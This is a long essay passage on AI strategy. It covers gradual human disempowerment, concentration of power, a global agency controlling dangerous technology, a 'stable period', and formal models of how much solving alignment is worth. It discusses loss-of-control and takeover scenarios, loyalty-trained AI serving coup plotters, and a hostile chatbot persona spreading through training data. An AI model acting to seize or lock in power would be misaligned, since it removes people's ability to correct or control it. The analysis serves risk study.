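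### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a larger reason is that companies need workers, armies need recruits and treasuries need taxpayers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

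In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. People earn money by working, and companies make what those people want to buy. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and money will mostly stop going to workers. Employers and students will also see less point in training for jobs that AI is about to take over, so people will fall even further behind. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so people could fail to see the collapse coming while their wages are still rising.

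Governments would need people less too. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position, and with AI police it would have less to fear from protests. Democracy can survive this kind of revenue, as it has in Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, whereas a government that could use AI for those jobs might not.

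Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that persuaded all its followers to stop eating would soon disappear. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread even if it was terrible for people. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of AI training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out something similar in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it only hints at the danger the paper describes.

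The different parts of society would find it harder to protect one another if the economy, the state and culture were all under strain for the same reason, which is that they no longer needed people. If wages disappear, for instance, the state can give people money, but they would then depend on the state for their income while paying it little in return, so they would have less leverage over it. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says people often respond to him that the state will fix the economy, that culture and democratic institutions will keep the state honest, and perhaps that the economy or the state will look after culture. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but all of them rely on systems that would be under the same strain.

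People might lose power and still end up richer than they are now. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. In the "absolute" kind, AI industries outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources toward its own ends. Someone who mainly cares about living standards may not agree that it's a catastrophe.

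### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

The chain begins with AI that does most work more cheaply than people. Competition makes companies and governments adopt it, ordinary people lose their income and leverage, and institutions stop serving them. In the last step, even the people at the top lose control. Tom Davidson, the coup report's first author, considers this the weakest step.

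In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that people will own the AI by default. If AI systems don't earn wages, their owners will get all the income they produce. If they do, competition between copies might push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, or governments could tax them. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. They have every reason to keep their power, and could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose it. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few hands. He guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The estimate comes from what he called very rough notes, but the reasoning behind it is good.

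Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power doesn't always remain real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, but now the authority only collects it in his name. Someone could own an AI company in much the same way the king "owns" the tax authority. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

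Another reader thought the example of kings supported the opposite conclusion, because kings had hardly lost their power gradually. The English rebelled against Charles I, beheaded him, and later overthrew James II. The French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what could happen to them. On this account, the closest parallel is a violent AI takeover in some countries, after which the others surrender.

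But the same reader accepted that persuasion had played a part. The French court read Voltaire, a critic of the aristocracy, because he was much wittier than its defenders. AI writers might talk people into giving up power in the same way. However, the aristocracy had nobody as witty on its side, whereas people who wanted to keep humans in charge could use AI to write for them.

Whether a few humans remain in charge may not matter much to most people, because they would have little influence either way. A small group of human rulers might at least want other humans to survive, though. The question matters more for deciding what to do. If Davidson is right, the safeguards against coups and monopolies are also the main safeguards here.

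### Could aligned AI warn people in time?

Many alignment researchers answer that someone with a capable AI that tries to do what they want could ask it whether a proposed law would leave them powerless. The AI could also read the law, vote their shares and negotiate for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI "delegates" of this sort as one remedy.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit responds that the AI probably won't be yours. The smarter an AI is, the more likely a powerful company or government made it, so it will be aligned with its maker first. By the time superintelligent AI exists, weaker AI will already have changed these institutions' goals. One defender of his position imagines a citizen who tells an AI he is worried about losing his influence. The AI agrees that he is losing it, but explains that it can't legally tell him how to destabilize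 the government and offers him mental-health advice.

A reader commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* was unsure whether it meant that most people will never get an AI aligned with them, even if making one costs nothing extra, or that people would lose influence even if everyone had one. Kulveit's answer supports the first claim much better than the second. A law that gave everyone access to a loyal and honest AI would largely address the first concern, provided that governments enforced the law against themselves.

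On the second point, the authors' argument relies on competition. Suppose two teams of people and AI are fighting for survival, and whichever has more power at the end of the week wins. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but insists that the humans stay in charge throughout. If that condition makes the second team any less powerful, the first team wins, and its humans may no longer be in control.

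But an aligned AI would return power to its owners afterwards, because they would want it back. The example therefore works best if the teams' AI is only roughly aligned, or if the teams can't tell whether it is aligned. One of the paper's authors said something similar in reply to Davidson. His main worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competitors wouldn't use a solution to the alignment problem even if they had one. That danger is serious, but it is one of alignment failure, and it would shrink if aligned AI became as cheap and capable as unsafe AI.

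Davidson tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment even in a world that has solved alignment, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his story, people prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Governments want to hear that their arms race is justified. Hardly anyone ends up with an honest AI adviser, although everyone could have had one. Davidson didn't think this was very likely, since employees of AI companies would want truthful AI for themselves and customers would notice errors they could check. Still, political leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available.

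Even honest advice wouldn't guarantee cooperation. Davidson imagines two countries that want a binding agreement between their AI systems. Each system has to inspect the other's code and training data for anything hidden. But neither country will give the other's AI access, because it might pass secrets back to its owner.

Davidson also sees less urgency here than with coups, because people could watch a slow process and use AI to help them respond. This is true as long as they still have enough power to act on what they see, but on the paper's account, the process weakens the votes, strikes and protests that people would use to stop it. Both points suggest that a response would be easiest early in the interval.

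*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a different assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could cause riots or an economic crisis that stopped investment in AI, and either might happen well before governments had AI police that let them ignore the unrest. If AI development later resumed, though, the interruption would only have delayed disempowerment.

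The proposed remedies are weaker than the diagnosis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI can own, and taxing the revenue it generates. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. If only one country adopted the rules, it might also fall behind the others. Davidson proposes that governments use AI taxes to give everyone some capital. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. This would give them an income that didn't depend on a new government decision each year.

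That would help, but people would still need the state to protect their property. Someone who lives entirely off investments would have nothing if they lost them, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn. And if countries that adopted such measures alone would fall behind, preventing gradual disempowerment would also require countries to coordinate.

### One agency with the most dangerous technology

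In the comments on *Recent AI control posts*, his 2016 roundup of essays, Christiano described one form that strong coordination could take, which he called a "singleton-lite". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Christiano's version would have sole access to the most dangerous technology, much as a modern state has an effective monopoly on violence.

He asked readers to imagine such an agency with exclusive access to all technology developed after 1950. Nobody else could run a powerful AI or build the computers for one, because the agency would control all the powerful computers, the factories that make their chips, and the advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis needed to build those factories. The 1950 date was an analogy, and a real agency might form gradually and control only technology developed after, for example, 2040.

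The agency would guard factories and data centres and look for criminals trying to build a parallel industry. It might not need to watch everybody, as Bostrom's camera tags would. Since building a parallel industry would take hundreds of people working together, Christiano thought the surveillance needn't be much more invasive than what police already do. He preferred this to a world in which everyone had powerful computers and the authorities watched closely enough to prevent harm.

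He thinks AI would make such an agency much easier to run, and that without progress on alignment the agency might not be stable at all. This suggests that alignment would improve the chances of coordination as well as buy time for it. But guarding factories can't stop dangerous technology that is made without them. One reader objected that anyone with a programming environment might be able to build a dangerous AI. Someone else might make a virus in a small laboratory. The agency would then fail unless it watched people much more closely.

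Several readers were appalled, and one said he would rather AI destroyed the world, because he thought even existential risk couldn't justify denying people basic liberties. Christiano asked how the arrangement's effect on liberty would differ from that of state control of nuclear weapons. Few people feel oppressed because they can't own nuclear weapons. Another reader added that licensed companies could still use powerful computers under supervision, just as companies run nuclear power stations.

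The critics answered that a ban on post-1950 technology would cover most of modern medicine, transport and communications. This wasn't quite fair to Christiano, whose future agency would leave existing technology alone. But people would still lose the benefits of the new technology, and these might be large for a general-purpose technology such as AI, unlike a bomb, which has very few peaceful uses.

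A harder objection to answer came from a critic who asked how well nuclear controls had worked on North Korea. Christiano conceded that the world had stopped most but not all of those who wanted nuclear weapons. Stopping most may not be enough for a destructive technology as he defines it. The world has survived nuclear weapons in nine countries because none of them has started a nuclear war. With a technology that a single reckless owner would use, one failure like North Korea could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The nuclear comparison is therefore reassuring about liberty but much less so about whether the agency would succeed.

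Readers also asked how anyone could remove the agency from power, and what could counterbalance it if nobody else had advanced technology. Christiano replied that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship, and that he had written "we can imagine X," not "we should strive to create X." Those are fair replies to the charge that he was advocating tyranny, but they don't explain how to remove the agency.

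Democracies are partly protected because soldiers and officials will probably stop obeying a president who refuses to leave office. An international agency with AI guards would need another safeguard. Its founders could divide control among several countries and have the guards obey whoever won the last election or vote of member states. These safeguards are much like those against coups, but the founders would have to get them right for the whole world.

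The weakest part of the plan is getting the agency founded. The countries and companies with the best AI would have to hand it over, and with it their main advantage over their rivals. The nuclear powers have kept their own bombs while asking other countries to do without them. Each country and company would also want to know who would run the agency before agreeing. If one country lost patience and imposed an agency on the rest, that would be hard to distinguish from a global coup.

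### A stable period

In 2017, MIRI described the more limited goal of moving from an "acute risk period", in which someone might destroy the world with advanced AI, to a "stable period", in which nobody can. People could wait until then to decide what the long-term future should be like, when they would have more time and better tools.

On this plan, the first aligned AI doesn't need to understand human values very well. MIRI's test case is an AI that can put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing any harm. An AI that reliable could perhaps also carry out a task that stopped everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He uses it to show how drastic the task would have to be, and says he doesn't plan to do it.

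The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a similar pause, the "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then thinks carefully about what it wants. One MIRI researcher thought the periods they mention were far too long, at least in calendar time. He said that if people could run simulated human minds at high speed, humanity might complete the reflection in a few years without rushing.

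A stable period is appealing because it lets people wait, discover their mistakes and change their minds. Without one, whoever builds the first very powerful AI might have to give it a permanent goal immediately, for fear that a rival will act first. A sceptic replied that any group able to stop everyone else would in effect be a world government, and would be tempted to use its power for other things. Controlling one kind of chip also wouldn't work forever, since people would find other ways to compute.

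Defenders of the plan accept the danger of corruption, but think a few extra years of it would be less risky than choosing humanity's future in a hurry. That seems plausible if the group is accountable to someone, but much less so otherwise. Even without corruption, the reflection could go wrong in the way Christiano fears, with persuasive AI leaving people content with worse values.

### What would make a change permanent?

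Even very powerful dictatorships have ended. Rulers died, soldiers changed sides, economies failed or other countries won. Aligned AI could weaken all of these.

| How dictatorships have ended | What aligned AI could change |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies and his successors disagree | AI goes on following his instructions, or better medicine keeps him alive |
| Soldiers and officials refuse to obey | AI does their jobs |
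| The economy fails because people can't or won't work | AI produces what the rulers need |
| A rival country defeats it or does visibly better | One power controls advanced AI everywhere |

No single change in the table would be enough for lock-in. A dictator with an AI army could still lose a war, and a world government that relied on human officials could still face a mutiny. A coup would probably remain reversible while other countries had comparable AI and someone outside the plot could inspect or retrain the systems. It would be much harder to reverse if the plotters controlled the training of new models, because they could make each generation loyal to them.

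Gradual disempowerment has a different point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes have needed people, and that societies which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated economy might not collapse even if it failed to meet those needs. People could still change course as long as they were able to run the farms, power stations and police without AI, even badly. Once switching it off would mean starvation, voters could no longer credibly threaten to do so. A country could test whether it still had the ability to change course by running without AI for a month, and it could pay people to keep the necessary skills.

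Generational turnover may also stop renewing politics. Davidson notes that culture often changes because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, as they leave their jobs and fall out of touch. But a president or company owner with AI staff might never have to retire.

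The founders of a singleton-lite would face a harder choice about whether its mandate should expire. They could have it end after twenty years unless the member countries renewed it. That would protect people from a bad agency, but people would still know how to make the dangerous technology, and it could kill everyone if the members quarrelled and let the mandate lapse. If the mandate could never lapse, the world would be stuck with the agency however bad it became. The founders could try to make the ban permanent but the people who enforce it replaceable. The agency's AI would then have to be loyal to the office of director rather than the person holding it, and hand over control to a new director even if the old one ordered it not to.

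## Models of one danger after another

Christiano wrote *Handling destructive technology* to answer the objection that solving alignment only delays the need for coordination. In *My recent posts*, a roundup for other alignment researchers, he said the essay was an attempt to explain the upside of alignment if humanity eventually has to build a singleton anyway.

According to the objection, solving alignment won't matter if people learn to manage dangerous technologies safely before anyone can build a catastrophic AI, because then nobody will build one. It also won't matter if people never learn this, because a later invention will ruin them even if the AI is aligned.

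One reader doubted the claim about getting the house in order early, arguing that institutions that can restrain humans might fail against something superhuman. Christiano answered that nobody would build the dangerous machine in a world that was fully in order.

The case for alignment depends on the possibility, which the objection leaves out, that people will coordinate only after the first powerful AI but before the next danger. Alignment would then decide the outcome, because people who had lost control to AI would never get the chance to coordinate.

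### How much is the delay worth?

Christiano put this into a formula in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a researcher who was more pessimistic than both Christiano and MIRI. P1 is the chance that people coordinate before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic if unaligned. P2 is the chance that they coordinate before the next destructive technology after that. P2 is at least as large as P1, because meeting the earlier deadline also means meeting the later one.

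| When people coordinate | Chance | If alignment is unsolved | If alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first powerful AI | P1 | They survive | They survive |
| During the interval | P2 − P1 | Catastrophe | They survive |
| Too late for the next danger, or never | 1 − P2 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Solving alignment changes the outcome only when people coordinate during the interval, so it is worth P2 − P1. If no further danger exists, people with aligned AI survive even if they never coordinate, and solving alignment is worth 1 − P1. Dividing one value by the other gives

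q = (P2 − P1) / (1 − P1),

which is the chance that people coordinate during the interval, given that they hadn't done so before it. Christiano put q at one half or more. On that estimate, later dangers reduce the value of alignment by at most a factor of two.

Suppose P1 is 0.1 and q is 0.5. Then P2 is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. Solving alignment would be worth 0.9 if there were no later dangers and 0.45 if there were one. That is half as much, but still a lot for solving a single technical problem.

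Christiano measured value as a fraction of everything humanity could achieve. He conceded that alignment might lose more than half its value if measured in money, because later dangers could also make other projects a better use of money. But he didn't expect his disagreement with Dai to reduce alignment's value by anything close to a factor of two. Both of them already expected destructive technologies, so one more danger would only bring the next deadline forward.

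He rightly called the model very crude. It assumes that unaligned AI means certain ruin, but Christiano later told AI Impacts that even unaligned AI is "probably not that bad", though he added that this was only a small part of why he was hopeful. The model also assumes that coordination is permanent, but it wouldn't last if the members of a global agency let its mandate lapse.

In Christiano's table, alignment is either solved or not, and work on it has no effect on P1. This further simplification matters more for the dispute with Nielsen. Let a be the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. The overall chance of survival is then P1 + (1 − P1) × a × q. With P1 at 0.1 and both a and q at 0.5, this is 32.5 per cent. Raising either a or q by ten percentage points adds 4.5 points. Raising P1 by ten adds 7.5, because people who coordinate before AI arrives are safe from both unaligned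 AI and whatever comes after it.

Nielsen thinks alignment work brings powerful AI closer, which would leave less time to coordinate first. Suppose a research programme raises a by two points and lowers P1 by two. The chance of survival falls from 32.5 to 31.9 per cent, so the programme does slight harm. A fairly small change in timing can therefore cancel a fairly small technical advance, which means Nielsen's criticism could be right even if alignment is extremely valuable, though an example with invented numbers can't show that it is.

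The formula also leaves out what a year's work on each problem would achieve. Christiano suspected that alignment was more effective to work on, but could imagine being wrong. He said the answer made little difference to his own choice, because he was comparatively good at alignment.

### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought that a probability of one half "seems really high". He read Christiano's essay as arguing only that AI could help with coordination as much as with inventing destructive technology. It doesn't follow that people would win the race at least half the time.

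He also thought that the next danger might not be a weapon. Suppose two AI systems could become more efficient by merging into one system with combined aims. An aligned AI would need to know what its owners ultimately value before it could merge safely, and its owners probably can't tell it. People can't use experiments or proofs to check their answers to questions about values, so their views tend to diverge, as they do on politics and religion. If the AI waits for its owners to decide, it may fall behind systems that don't wait, but if it guesses, it may make a mistake that can't be undone.

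Christiano regarded the danger of people acting on half-finished philosophy as similar to that of a destructive technology, but thought weapons were the much larger problem. Institutions strong enough to stop anyone from using a weapon could also stop people from acting on such philosophy.

Dai replied that the two cases differ in who would want an agreement. Nearly every AI, aligned or not, would lose from a war that destroyed everything, so nearly all would have reason to help prevent it. But an unaligned AI with simple goals would gain if the aligned ones paused to think, so it would have no reason to join a pact to wait. Another participant answered that unaligned AIs might be as unsure as aligned ones about what they ultimately wanted.

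Dai's contrast is strongest if unaligned systems exist alongside aligned ones. If every AI is aligned with somebody, careful owners still have to worry about hasty ones, but the same is true of weapons. This contrast is a good reason to expect a lower q for some dangers than for others, a difference that a single number for "the next danger" leaves out. Dai returned to the subject about two years later in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019).

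### A race between coordination and invention

Dai's doubt about one half is easier to assess with a model of the interval itself. The following one is only an illustration and comes from neither Christiano nor Dai. Suppose that without transformative AI, coordination would arrive at a rate c and the next destructive technology at a rate d. A rate of 0.02 a year means roughly a 2 per cent chance each year, and an average wait of 50 years. AI multiplies the rate of coordination by m and the rate of danger by k. At any moment the odds of coordination arriving next, as against the danger, are mc to kd, so the chance that coordination comes first is

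q = mc / (mc + kd).

With c and d both at 0.02 and P1 at 0.1, the results are:

| Speed-up of coordination (m) | Speed-up of danger (k) | Chance that coordination comes first (q) | Average wait until one of them arrives | Value of solving alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 25 years | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 2.5 years | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/6 | 4.2 years | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2 | 5/6 | 4.2 years | 0.75 |

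If AI speeds up both equally, the interval becomes much shorter in calendar time, but the odds that it ends well stay the same. Dai was therefore right that equal help isn't enough to establish a q of one half, because the odds would have to be even to begin with. Someone who thought that coordination without AI would arrive at a rate of only 0.005 a year would get a q of one fifth, however much AI sped up both.

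In this model, how much AI speeds up research matters less than the ratio of that speedup to the speedup in diplomacy. If k is 10 and m is 2, solving alignment is worth a third of what Christiano's lowest estimate implied.

The formula may also overstate the chance of coordinating in time, because it assumes that coordination could happen on any day. Suppose instead that it always takes exactly 50 years of negotiation, which AI shortens to 25. If the danger arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance that it does not arrive within those 25 years is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the table. Real treaties fall somewhere in between, because a frightened government can sign within a week a treaty it had refused to discuss for a decade, but building an inspectorate still takes time.

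### If people survive a danger they failed to manage

So far, any danger that arrives before coordination has counted as fatal. This seems too strict, because nuclear weapons arrived without strong coordination and people have survived them to date.

Let s be the chance of surviving a danger that nobody has managed. The survivors then face the same race again with the next technology. If E is the chance that people eventually coordinate, they can do so this time, with chance q, or they can fail, survive, and be back where they started:

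E = q + (1 − q) × s × E, which gives E = q / (1 − (1 − q)s).

| | No chance of surviving an unmanaged danger | Half | Nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1/6 | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| q = 1/2 | 50% | 67% | 91% |

A world that is poor at diplomacy but good at surviving disasters does better than one that has even odds of coordinating but cannot survive a failure to do so. Stored food, spare vaccine capacity and shelters would raise s, and none of them needs a treaty. The table holds s constant from one danger to the next, which is optimistic. Survivors of a terrible plague might find it easier to agree on a ban, or they might have lost the institutions needed to enforce it.

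Christiano told AI Impacts that most things can't destroy 10 per cent of the expected value of the future, because a hundred such things would leave almost nothing. If each destroyed 10 per cent of what was left, about 0.003 per cent would remain. He gave this as a reason to start out sceptical of any claim that a particular problem is that serious.

Alignment was an exception for him. In 2019 he estimated that the problem reduced the future's expected value by about 10 per cent, a figure he said he had made up. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he put the reduction at 10 or 20 per cent. These figures allow for the chance that alignment turns out fine. If people definitely failed at it as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100 per cent. Ten successive losses of 20 per cent each would leave about 11 per cent of the original value.

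The argument would persuade only someone who already believes that the future has much expected value left. A pessimist could accept the hundred problems and conclude that the future is worth almost nothing, and Bostrom's urn model does not guarantee that the number of black balls is small. The arithmetic does show that each unsolved problem reduces the value of solving the others. If alignment is one of ten problems that each remove 10 per cent of the future's value, 35 per cent remains. Solving alignment raises this to 39 per cent, a gain of about four points instead of the ten it would bring if it were the only problem.

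### What is one catastrophe averted worth?

People who believe that existential risk is high often also believe that reducing it is enormously valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad showed that if the risk stays high, the second belief doesn't follow from the first and may well be false.

Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity gets through it, and that the chance of extinction is r in every century. The chance of getting through n centuries is (1 − r) to the power of n. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

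v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every term in the sum depends on surviving this century, so the total becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r, which is fv more than the original value.

The answer does not depend on the risk r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, and removing it altogether is worth one century, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then survives for less time on average, and the two effects cancel. With r at 0.2, for example, the future is worth four centuries, and halving this century's risk makes it worth four and a half.

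Thorstad's result changes greatly if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. If the risk is 0.2 this century and 0.001 in each later one, people who survive this century can expect a future worth 1,000 centuries, counting the present one. Halving today's risk raises their chance of reaching that future from 0.8 to 0.9, which adds 100 centuries' worth of value, compared with half a century's worth in Thorstad's result.

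The two calculations differ by a factor of 200, entirely because of what happens after the present danger. This is a problem for anyone who says both that transformative AI is one of an endless series of dangers and that preventing this one is worth almost any sacrifice. They need a reason to expect the series to end, or at least to become much less dangerous.

In Christiano's model, the risk falls because people coordinate, and coordination doesn't have to be likely for reducing today's risk to be worth a lot. If there is only a one in six chance that people coordinate by the end of the century and bring the risk down to 0.001 per century, and the risk otherwise stays at 0.2 forever, then halving today's risk is worth about 17 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the one in six chance that people coordinate.

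Thorstad's simplest case also assumes that every century has the same value. If the second century is instead worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, halving a constant risk of 0.2 is worth two and a half times the value of this century. That is five times as much as in the simplest case, but still far from astronomical.

### Could growth make the world safer?

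A time of perils might also end because people become richer. In an early version of his work on growth and existential risk, the economist Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of survival in the long run, and even brief stagnation could be harmful.

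Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) gives two reasons why speeding up technology in general can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The simpler one is that people spend less time at each level of technology. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, getting through a level in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the chance of a catastrophe at that level from about 39 per cent to 22 per cent.

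Their other reason is that a richer society will sacrifice more for safety, because growth makes extra consumption matter less and the future more valuable. In one standard formula for how much people benefit from consumption, someone who becomes ten times as rich loses only a tenth as much well-being by giving up 1 per cent of their consumption. Risk might therefore rise and then fall as the world gets richer, as some kinds of pollution have done. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist for whom such patterns are named.

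Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation, which earlier models had treated as perfectly safe, is dangerous if any risky technology already exists. People who stop inventing things keep the dangers they have and don't discover protections against them. The rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people safer and lets them consume more.

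These results don't guarantee that catastrophe will be avoided. Aschenbrenner found that it may be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy while research brings rapidly diminishing returns. The 2024 argument is also about an acceleration that affects every kind of technology equally, so it wouldn't apply to AI that speeds up the design of viruses more than the installation of air filters.

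The most damaging criticism is of the models' assumption that a planner decides how much to spend on safety by weighing it against consumption on behalf of society. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries that had solved their coordination problems and understood the risks could already have low risk and high consumption. If they haven't solved those problems, getting richer isn't the solution, because a country will pay for dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest however rich it is. The Cold War supports this objection, since both superpowers grew much richer while building their arsenals.

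So the planner already has most of what Christiano means by coordination. Growth may explain why a well-governed world would spend more on safety as it got richer, but it doesn't explain how rivals would come to be governed together. A second commenter was glad someone had worked through the model but thought people probably shouldn't let it change their beliefs very much. That seems right about whether the interval will end well, but the distinction between risks that depend on time and risks that depend on progress is more widely useful.

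### Slowing down

Several economic models from 2026 apply this distinction to the development of AI. In one of them, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, slower research increases the state risk because people spend more months living with each generation of AI. It does not change the transition risk, which depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast.

The baseline in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, with the two kinds of risk contributing equally. Models like this add up risk as a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of survival is e to the power of −H. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39, or about 0.69 from each kind of risk.

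If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything in the extra time, the state risk would double, H would rise to 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 per cent. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, however, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by 0.36. If that year came before any of the danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 39 per cent.

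Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how a laboratory could get such a year without falling far behind. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, a year late. Because its computing power quadruples each year, it then needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the original pace, and can use many of the others for more safety research. In one version the risk falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years.

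The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of control to misaligned AI, so these figures are about the danger that comes before the interval. They also rest on judgment, because the 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. If it fell below 57 per cent of the assumed value, no policy could keep the monthly risk under his chosen limit without delaying development by more than a year.

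The same accounting applies once alignment is solved. Slowing research would postpone the next destructive technology, but the existing dangers would continue, and the delay would be worth having only if people used it to coordinate. In the race between coordination and invention, suppose a slowdown cut k from 10 to 5 while diplomats kept their AI, so that m stayed at 2. The chance that coordination comes first would rise from 17 to 29 per cent. If the slowdown halved m as well, the chance would stay at 17 per cent, and both coordination and invention would be expected later.

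### When is the risk worth taking?

Another drawback of delay is that people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligent AI could cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

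In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If AI goes well, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability p of killing everyone then gives (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 97 per cent. If medicine adds only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent.

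This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. Each year of waiting gives people about a one in 40 chance of dying before they can benefit, so waiting is worthwhile only while the AI risk is falling fast enough to outweigh that. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. The best delay is therefore only eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, but a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

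| Safety progress | Best delay if the initial risk is 20% | Best delay if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 10% a year | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% a year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast and pointless if it progresses very slowly. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year and safety research achieves nothing, a 50 per cent risk is never worth taking. For many settings, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

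A planner willing to accept a large risk from transformative AI may still give up a great deal to avoid it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who compares a risky transformative AI with a safe one that costs a share of everyone's consumption each year. Even on risk estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting such dangers, the planner would permanently give up at least 10 per cent of consumption to avoid the risk.

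Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years leaves out later dangers. He expects aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, so he in effect assumes that it helps protection more than destruction. If there were instead a 1 per cent chance each year after a successful launch that some later technology would kill everyone, life expectancy would be about 93 years, and the acceptable risk from AI would fall from 97 per cent to 57 per cent. With a 2 per cent chance each year, it would fall to 17 per cent. The same technologies might also arrive later without superintelligence, which would shorten the 40 years of life expected without it and raise these thresholds somewhat. Someone thinking only of their own lifespan would therefore have a reason to want coordination in place before the launch, even if they were sure that the AI would do what it was told.

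## How long the interval might last, and whether it can be used

The length of the interval depends on how much research separates aligned transformative AI from the next destructive technology, and on how fast that research goes. Nobody knows how much research is needed. If it would take 30 years at today's pace, it would take ten years at three times the pace and three years at ten times the pace.

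### A century in a decade

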